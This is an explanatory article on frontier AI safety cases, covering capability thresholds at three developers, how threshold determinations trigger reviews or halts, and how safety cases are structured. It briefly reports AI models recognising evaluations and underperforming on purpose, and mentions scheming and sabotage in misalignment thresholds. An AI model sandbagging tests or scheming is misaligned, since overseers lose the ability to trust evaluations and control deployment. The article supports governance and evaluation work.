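# Safety Case Reviews Triggered by AI Capability Thresholds, and the Decision to Halt Development or Deployment

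## What a safety case is and how AI developers came to use one

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The organisation that wants to build or run the system normally writes the case, and reviewers look for faults in it before a major decision. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil have used safety cases for decades. Since 2024, some developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, have begun to adopt the method.

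The concern is severe harm, for example from a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon or that breaks into computer networks on its own. When tests suggest that a model has such an ability, its developer may have to produce a safety case before going further. If the safety case fails, the developer is supposed to halt, which means stopping or delaying training, testing, internal use or public release until it has met stated conditions.

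A safety case differs from other safety paperwork by putting the burden of proof on the developer, so a regulator or a worried employee does not have to prove that a system is dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) starts from the assumption that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is not. A checklist cannot show that a system is safe, because it records only that the developer followed certain practices, and a set of test results cannot show it either.

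If a model fails every task in a test of weapons-related biology, the developer still has to explain why those failures mean the model could not help a real attacker. According to *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), the developer must show that the tasks represent the routes an attacker would take, that the testers trained the model on the tasks enough to bring out whatever ability it has, and that the model will stay incapable even as people modify it or connect it to better tools. Any of these claims may be false, and a reviewer can challenge them only if the developer has written them down.

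Some models clearly have the dangerous ability, so their developers have to base the argument on safeguards. Safeguards are any measures that lower the risk from a capability, such as security around the model's files, filters against misuse, limits on who gets access, and monitoring. The developer has to show that the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, is low enough.

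There is no agreed threshold for how low the risk must be. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a probability below 0.1% that the system causes a catastrophe during its deployment. Buhl and colleagues treat even a one-in-ten-million yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people as unacceptable. For a one-year deployment, the two figures differ by a factor of 10,000. Both are illustrations, not proposals, but they show how widely interpretations of "safe enough" can vary.

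### Piper Alpha and the offshore rules

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates Britain's first formal safety cases to 1965, in the nuclear industry. Offshore oil is the more instructive example because the law there lets a regulator keep an installation shut. On 6 July 1988, a hydrocarbon release on Piper Alpha, a North Sea production platform, led to explosions and a fire that killed 167 men. At that time, every installation had to follow the same rigid regulations, and inspectors checked that it did, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *SAFETY MANAGEMENT CHANGING IN U.K. NORTH SEA* (1991). An operator who passed inspection had no general duty to consider what else might go wrong.

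Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that the owner or operator of every installation prepare a safety case and submit it to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. The resulting regulations took effect in May 1993. According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), an operator had to demonstrate that it had adequate systems for managing health and safety, and measures to reduce the risk from major accidents to the lowest level "reasonably practicable". After a transitional period ended on 30 November 1995, it became unlawful to run an installation without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

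The regime has changed since then but kept that core. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) describes how the 2005 revision replaced repeated submissions with one safety case for the whole life of an installation. The operator had to review it thoroughly every five years and get HSE's acceptance before making any significant change. This cut the number of submissions over a typical 25-year life from about 16 to 6. New rules in 2015 kept these requirements and added others. Such a regime is harder to apply to a frontier model, because a developer may alter the model many times in a year.

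In 1995 HSE reported evidence that risk had fallen substantially under the offshore rules, at a cost to the industry of £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of that year. But HSE was judging its own regulations, and other causes contributed. Of the 21 companies in its management survey, nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, while ten of the other twelve gave most of the credit to Cullen's report. Many managers also found the process too bureaucratic. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work in any industry, though most practitioners believe they do.

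### The stages of a frontier model's development

Development begins with pre-training, in which the developer trains a neural network to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, and often images and other data. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve these predictions. It runs for months on thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

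In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program or solving a mathematical problem. A grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models gain much of their skill at long, practical tasks in this stage, including skills an attacker would want.

Evaluation means testing what the model can do and how it behaves. Developers evaluate intermediate versions during training as well as the finished model. Internal deployment usually comes next, when the developer's own staff and systems use the model before or without any public release. They may use it to write the company's code or, in an example from Clymer and colleagues, to automate machine learning research. Public release comes last. The developer may offer access through an app or a programming interface, which it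 can later restrict, or publish the weights, which it cannot take back.

A halt can happen at any of these points, and the public may not see it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra models, then unreleased, might have a critical level of cyber capability. It required its strictest security for all work on them and kept a significant number of training and evaluation jobs paused until it could move them into better-protected environments. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered this halt. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, accordingly divides precautions by stage: sealed-off test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release.

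### From safety frameworks to safety cases

Before AI companies wrote safety cases, they wrote safety frameworks, which are published policies on severe risks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The evaluation group METR introduced the idea in 2023, and a company piloted the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

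Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds, which are defined levels of dangerous ability that trigger further duties once a model reaches them or the developer cannot rule out that it has. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. "Critical" covers, among other things, enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

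The frameworks are less uniform about stopping. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve and for halting development in eight. Only Cohere's had neither.

A framework applies to all of a company's frontier models, and it can require safeguards at a certain capability level without explaining why those safeguards are enough, or why a model just below that level is harmless. Buhl and colleagues propose that developers give this explanation in a safety case. Each safety case covers one system, and the developer has to justify the framework's thresholds as well as show that it kept to them.

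In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues set out the first detailed scheme for AI safety cases because they were dissatisfied with calls for "evidence of safety" that never specified the evidence. They sorted the possible arguments into four kinds, from showing that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe to relying on the judgement of trustworthy AI advisers. In October, Buhl and colleagues described how companies and regulators could use safety cases in their decisions.

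Companies were also starting to include safety cases in their policies. The UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI, now the AI Security Institute) noted in 2024 that Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in its sketch of rules for more capable models. Google DeepMind had included a safety case, checked by a red team (a group that plays the attacker), in one of its levels of deployment safeguards. AISI began a research programme on safety cases but warned that nobody could yet write a full one for models much more advanced than those of the time.

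Writing safety cases into a policy is easier than basing decisions on them. Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 arguing that its models lacked the ability to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden goals while appearing cooperative. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers could not establish whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as research.

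Safety engineers have a different complaint. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. In aviation or nuclear power, work on the safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. AI developers have mostly written theirs about a finished model, just before deployment. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made over years, not merely because it didn't crash in testing.

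Events have pushed developers some way towards this view. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, goes further and proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the documents it has in mind for now may be less than full safety cases. A review at the reinforcement learning stage still comes after pre-training, which is later than Feakins and colleagues would like.

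### The process from test to restart

The developer tests a model during and after training. If the model reaches a capability threshold, or the testers cannot rule that out, the developer writes a safety case for the step it wants to take next, whether that is more training, internal deployment or release. Reviewers inside or outside the company look for weaknesses in the case. The safety case and the reviewers' findings then go to the decision-makers, who either accept the remaining risk or order a halt. During a halt, the developer can strengthen its safeguards, narrow the planned use or gather better evidence, and then submit a revised case.

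Who holds that authority varies widely. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises a version in which third-party auditors can force a company to stop development until it has answered their concerns. OpenAI's training guidelines give the veto to the company's own senior leaders, according to 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

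A review also doesn't have to end in a halt. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in the same month that OpenAI was tightening its practices over Astra, Anthropic concluded in a 186-page report that its most capable models needed no pause, provided it followed the safeguards described there.

### Three meanings of "mandatory"

Companies and commentators often call a step in this process mandatory or required. The word covers duties of very different strength.

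The duty most often comes from the company's own policy. The developer writes the policy, judges whether it has complied, and can change the policy; all twelve frameworks in the December 2025 survey provided for updates. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit emerging law, and said that its internal practices under the Preparedness Framework go beyond current legal requirements. Where a policy goes beyond the law, staff and directors can insist that the company follow it, but outsiders usually cannot enforce it.

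A developer can also take on a duty through an agreement with an outside party, such as an assessor or a customer. How enforceable that duty is depends on the terms. A contract may give the other party a remedy in court, but the Seoul commitments were voluntary pledges, and a company that breaks one risks little more than its reputation.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which makes some of the promises they wrote themselves legally binding. Developers still choose most of what they promise, and they do not need a regulator to accept a safety case before they train or release a model. Britain makes it an offence to run an oil platform without an accepted safety case but has no equivalent rule for AI. AISI wrote in October 2026 that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

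## How crossing a capability threshold triggers a review

The timing of a safety case review depends on where the developer sets its capability thresholds and how sure it must be that a model has reached one. In each of the three determinations described in this section, the developer acted on uncertainty or a forecast, without showing that any model had reached a threshold.

### The thresholds at three companies

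Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI research. They differ on cyberattack and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The table shortens their definitions. Anthropic's come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026 and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December. OpenAI's date from April 2025, and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

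| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making known weapons; or replacing the rare experts needed for novel ones | High: meaningful help to novices with known threats. Critical: enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat | Enough help to actors with low to medium resources to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
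| Cyberattack | None | High: automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: doing so against many hardened critical systems without human help | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Replacing all research staff at competitive cost; or doubling the pace of AI progress | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated AI research | Progress well above historical rates; or automating any Google AI research team at similar cost |
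| Misalignment | Systems with enough access, reliance and subterfuge that serious sabotage is plausible | No separate threshold | Enough situational awareness and stealth that the company cannot rule out loss of human control |

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that such weapons now require. The company has in mind a well-funded team that would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Its misalignment threshold requires that a system be "highly relied on" and have extensive access to sensitive assets, so the same model could fall below the threshold in a phone app and above it inside an AI company.

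Anthropic has no cyber threshold. If it had made the same finding that OpenAI made about Astra's cyber capability, the model would not have crossed any threshold in Anthropic's table. Anthropic could still have paused, since its policy allows it to do so whenever it thinks fit.

Anthropic defines its threshold for AI research unusually precisely. A model meets it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, provided that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of it. Anthropic compares this pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models.

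Because progress compounds, doubling its pace squares the yearly gain. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At double the pace, two years of progress would happen in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in that year, which would normally take three years.

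Company policies also differ on what happens after a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI ties its thresholds to safeguards, as the previous section described. In its table, Anthropic recommends that any developer past a threshold "make a strong argument" that its models will not lead to the harm in question. That amounts to a safety case, but the advice is for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations unilaterally. Its own commitments are narrower. Once a model crosses the AI research threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report that covers the model and has significant redactions. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, whatever the tests show, so much of its reviewing is scheduled rather than triggered by a threshold.

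### From a test to a formal determination

The process begins with evaluation. To test a model fairly, testers use elicitation, which may mean letting the model reason step by step, giving it tools, training it further on similar tasks, or having it produce many answers and keeping the best. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, because an attacker with months to spare may find techniques that a hurried tester missed. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its policy's change log that some of its evaluations in the policy's first year lacked basic elicitation techniques, although it thought the risk of badly underestimating its models was low.

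Developers test at intervals, so a model can cross a capability threshold between two tests. An alert threshold is meant to prevent this. It is set far enough below the capability threshold that the developer has time to look more closely before the model gets there. Google DeepMind builds its process around such alerts. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the capability threshold.

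The margin has to be wider than the progress a model can make before the next test, and nobody can predict that progress well. Anthropic's first policy called for a margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. The company conceded in October 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin and that its techniques could not give confident predictions. Cyber skills can improve enough between tests to exceed a margin. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model breaks into practice systems, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. If a developer had tested only those two models, with an alert at 50% and a threshold at 75%, the second model would have crossed both at once.

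Before a high test score counts as crossing a threshold, someone has to judge whether the model's success would carry over to a real laboratory or a defended network. OpenAI follows up its automated tests with "deep dives", such as trials with human participants and attacks by expert testers. Its internal Safety Advisory Group then considers the results and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The duties in a developer's framework follow from a formal determination about the threshold, so delaying that determination also delays the duties.

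### "Has crossed" and "cannot rule out"

A framework can require action once the evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold, or it can require action unless the evidence shows that the model has not. The second rule is stricter because it also requires action when the evidence is inconclusive, and there is usually a great deal of uncertainty.

Suppose a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards if it succeeds in more than 5% of attempts at a certain cyberattack. Testers run 30 attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The highest rate still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

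(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

After 30 straight failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the model succeeds less than about 10% of the time, but it can't rule out a 5% success rate. A model with that rate would still fail 30 times in a row about one time in five. Ruling out 5% takes 59 attempts without a success, or 93 if one attempt succeeds. Ruling out 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success, which is feasible for short questions but expensive for tasks that take a model days.

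Proving that the model has crossed the threshold is also hard. With 30 attempts, the testers would need at least five successes to show, at the same level of confidence, that the rate is above 5%. With four or fewer, they could not show whether the rate is above or below 5%, so the developer could go ahead under the "has crossed" rule but would have to act under the "cannot rule out" rule.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what a real attacker would do. Sixty attempts at one narrow task provide little evidence about other tasks.

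The stricter rule imposes safeguards on some models that don't need them, and legitimate users, such as biologists, may find the models less helpful. As models improve, every new model may also trigger the rule, making it work much like a standing requirement. By December 2025, according to Axios, OpenAI was already planning and testing as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity.

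### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard, a stronger set of protections against weapons misuse and model theft that it had not applied to any earlier model. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed a model to stay on the lower standard only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. Anthropic had been able to rule out that earlier models had crossed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but it could not rule this out for Opus 4. It had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

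In Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that in internal tests the model had been better than its predecessors at advising novices on how to make biological weapons. He said Anthropic's modelling suggested that a user might be able to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. Anthropic released the model with the extra protections. The policy worked as intended, but this was an easy case because the protections were ready and Anthropic did not have to delay the launch to build them.

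### Astra, August 2026

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reports that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI based this conclusion on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

To be Critical, a model must be able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general instruction. OpenAI called its evidence preliminary and kept testing, but imposed its stricter security rules and pauses without waiting for the results. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI still wrote only that Astra "may" meet the threshold.

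*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. The company therefore had to work out many of the requirements after the finding. In its August statement, it promised to revise the framework to cover safeguards across both training and deployment.

### Anthropic's AI research threshold, November 2026

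The third determination became public in a securities filing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording through three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share offering. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the AI research threshold. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". It had not observed the doubling in current models. The day before, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

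These statements can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's rate of progress. Expected progress is a sensible basis for this kind of trigger. By the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already done. But outsiders cannot check the forecast because, as Zinner notes, Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

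Five days before the determination, METR published an assessment based on unusual access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing researchers and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

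The public part of the evidence is a benchmark index that combines scores from many tests. By this measure, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. So the public data are compatible with a doubling but do not establish one. METR had more evidence than this, but disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

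Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, drew a firmer conclusion from the same report, arguing on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted evidence. Cotra also estimated how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. If overall progress doubles without faster growth in computing power, algorithmic progress must speed up by a factor of two to three. This progress depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the required increase in labour is the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raised the estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries run out sooner at the faster pace. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of about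 twelve times, which gives the estimate some support, though people are poor judges of their own productivity and the estimate is sensitive to the model's assumptions.

METR also criticised Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under two and added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at both organisations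 leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

Anthropic's policy counts the AI research threshold as met only when the company determines that it has been crossed. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, the admission in the private report would have been enough to meet the threshold in August, about three months before Anthropic declared it met.

### Where the trigger fails

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". If a model is holding back, 60 failures in a row, or even 6,000, would not show how often it would succeed if it tried.

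Tests also become saturated once models score close to the maximum, and can then no longer distinguish a strong model from a dangerous one. METR found that the benchmarks behind its estimate for Anthropic were increasingly saturated, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Developers then have to rely more on judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had become increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its AI research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. Its risk report that month drew on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey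 was small and its questions were too coarse.

Anthropic had addressed this problem by promising to write a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This requires more reviews, but they don't depend on a determination that nobody can make with confidence.

Even when the tests work, vague definitions let two careful people disagree about whether a model "significantly" helps a novice, and the developer decides who is right. Anthropic admits in its current policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. Precise definitions don't remove the problem. Anthropic defined its AI research threshold down to the meaning of "double", and informed people still disagreed about whether the company had reached it.

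Developers can also rewrite a threshold as they approach it. Anthropic changed its threshold definitions in March 2025 and again in February, April and May 2026. The February change is the hardest to defend. On February 10, the company said it was struggling to rule out that a model had reached the existing threshold, the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On February 24, it replaced the whole policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold, and a model now has to be able to replace the entire research staff, or the pace of progress has to double. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic's original policy had also committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

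Anthropic presented the February rewrite as a response to competition, since a careful developer that stops alone may leave the lead to a careless one. The April revision cleared up a real ambiguity between doubling AI progress and doubling researchers' productivity. Some rewriting is unavoidable when nobody knows in advance what a dangerous model will look like. But when a company raises a threshold after it can no longer rule out that its model has crossed it, outsiders have no good way to tell whether the company has learned something or wants to avoid the consequences. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure may be sensible.

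Finally, the test may come too late. OpenAI made its finding about Astra after internal work on the model had begun, so it had to stop activities that it might not have started with an earlier warning. Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Testing more often helps, but in October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

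### Risk and compute thresholds as alternatives

Some of these weaknesses affect any trigger that depends on measuring capability. A compute threshold instead triggers duties based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training begins, so this trigger cannot come too late, and a model cannot avoid it by deliberately underperforming on tests.

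Computing power is a poor measure of danger, and it becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year, as in Anthropic's example, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and fall below the EU's threshold soon after. In its assessment, METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration had not come from faster growth in training compute, so a regulator watching only compute would have missed it.

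A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of the harm itself, such as the 0.1% chance of catastrophe that Clymer and colleagues used as an illustration. It comes closest to what people care about and, unlike a capability threshold, accounts for safeguards. The two can differ widely, as when METR thought the July models might have crossed the capability threshold while the risk remained low. Google DeepMind combines the two by defining several of its capability thresholds in terms of added expected harm.

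Risk is hard to measure. To estimate the chance that a model contributes to a biological attack, a developer has to guess how many people would try, how many would have failed without the model, and how well the safeguards would hold. Errors in these guesses multiply. Given this uncertainty, a developer that wanted to go ahead could choose assumptions that kept the estimate below the limit. A capability threshold is a cruder guide to risk, but a reviewer can rerun the test that shows whether a model has crossed it. It is therefore a better trigger for a review, though the review itself still has to assess risk.

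## What a safety case contains

After a threshold triggers a review, the developer has to produce a safety case that reviewers can check. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components: objectives, evidence, arguments and scope. The objectives define "safe enough". The evidence consists of observable facts, such as test results, and the arguments explain why those facts show that the system meets the objectives. The scope sets out the conditions under which the safety case holds.

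### The four components

An objective can be a limit on risk, such as a maximum yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people. Many industries use two limits. Operators may not run a system whose risk is above the upper limit, and they don't have to improve one whose risk is below the lower limit. Between the two, they must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which is the test Britain applies to oil platforms. Other objectives are comparative. For example, makers of self-driving cars often try to show that their car is at least as safe as a human driver.

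AI developers can rarely measure risk directly, so Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use substitute objectives, such as keeping a model below a capability threshold. These are easier to test, but developers also have to show that a model that meets them is safe. Regulators set the objective in most industries, but AI developers usually set their own, so reviewers have to check whether it is strict enough before checking whether the model meets it.

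The scope describes the system, who can use it and how long the case is valid. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, anyone with a free account can use the model online, and an AI assistant flags suspicious activity to a member of staff. The developer allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and for some further training. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case. If it published the weights, the case would no longer apply, because nobody would be monitoring the users.

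The scope of a safety case is particularly hard to define for general-purpose models. An engineer can list most of what might happen on an oil platform, but a chatbot's users may ask it for anything. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers may have to write cases for specific applications instead of for general release, which would be safer but give up much of the models' commercial value.

Evidence can include tests, mathematical models, formal proofs, expert judgement and records of the developer's own procedures. Reviewers need to check whether the evidence is accurate, for example by rerunning some of the tests, and whether it supports the claim, which is easier to neglect. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes using capture-the-flag exercises to assess whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could carry out a whole cyberattack by itself. A model that does badly on these exercises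 can't automate an attack from start to finish. But it might still save a human attacker a lot of time on steps the exercises leave out, so Google did not use the scores to rule out that danger.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Safety engineers often draw a safety case as a tree. In a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, the top claim might be "this model is safe enough for this use". The author divides it into sub-claims that together should imply it, and keeps dividing those until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. At each join, the author argues that the sub-claims are sufficient, or that a test result supports the claim above it. Goal Structuring Notation builds a similar tree out of goals, strategies and solutions. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in Goal Structuring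 Notation.

Suppose a developer wants to claim that offering a model online for one year poses no unacceptable risk of a biological attack. It could divide the claim as follows, using kinds of evidence from Buhl and colleagues' example.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The developer has identified every serious way in which the model could contribute to an attack | A report on how it searched for risks, checked by outsiders |
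| A model below certain capability limits could not contribute much in any of those ways | Consultation with named experts |
| The model is below those limits | Test results, with the methods and code |
| Skilled outsiders cannot get much more out of the model than the developer could | A report from an external red team |
| Better tools and further training will not take the model past the limits within the year | A forecast based on past trends |

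Writers of safety cases leave out the arguments more often than any other part. Feakins and colleagues found a published template for an AI safety case that attached evidence directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack. A reader of such a case sees a claim and a test result, but no explanation of why the result supports the claim.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence. For example, a defeater for the third sub-claim might be that the model recognised the tests and held back. Reviewers number each defeater after the claim it attacks, so D1.2-1 is the first defeater of claim 1.2. It stays on the diagram until the developer deals with it by finding evidence against it, changing the system, or narrowing the claim until the defeater no longer applies. If none of these works, the doubt remains as part of the residual risk,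 and the case is incomplete until someone assesses that risk and openly accepts it.

Small doubts add up because all the sub-claims have to be true. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the five above, and they are independent, the confidence that all five hold is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

If a safety case depends on five independent sub-claims and a reviewer is 95% confident in each, the chance that all five are true is about 77%. With twenty sub-claims, it falls to about 36%. To be 95% confident in all five, the reviewer would need to be about 99% confident in each.

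Sub-claims about one model are seldom independent, since a single mistake about how to test it could undermine several of them. If five sub-claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is at least 75%, and it reaches 95% only if they are either all true or all false. If a sub-claim is false, a disaster may still not happen, but the developer no longer has a good argument that it won't.

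### Inability arguments

The simplest argument for safety is that the model could not cause the harm even if it or its user tried. Nearly all early frontier safety cases take this form. The developer identifies the ways harm could occur, picks an ability that each one requires, and shows that the model lacks it. If the model does lack it, the argument does not depend on the model's goals or on whether its filters work.

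The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* applies this reasoning. It treats a model that reaches none of the company's capability levels as acceptable to develop and deploy, because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to the harms in question. Google requires what it calls a supplemental safety case only once a model reaches a critical level, when the company can no longer argue that the model lacks those capabilities.

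The required evidence is hard to produce. Google tested its models with multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry because an attacker would need that knowledge, though it would not be enough on its own. A low score is therefore reassuring, but a high score is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. For Gemini 3 Pro, the company also considered preliminary results from a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, which tested whether language models helped novices more than an internet connection alone. The trial measured the danger much more directly, but it used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Laboratory trials take so long that the developer may have replaced the model by the time the results are ready.

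Inability arguments also stop holding as models improve. In 2025, Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 12 hard cyber challenges, set at the level of an experienced professional, and it solved six. By November, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google could still conclude that Gemini 3 Pro was below its critical level for cyberattacks, partly because Google had added a harder set of 13 challenges, none of which the model completed from start to finish. Harder tests can extend an inability argument only until models pass those too. In August 2026, OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached even OpenAI's highest level of cyber capability.

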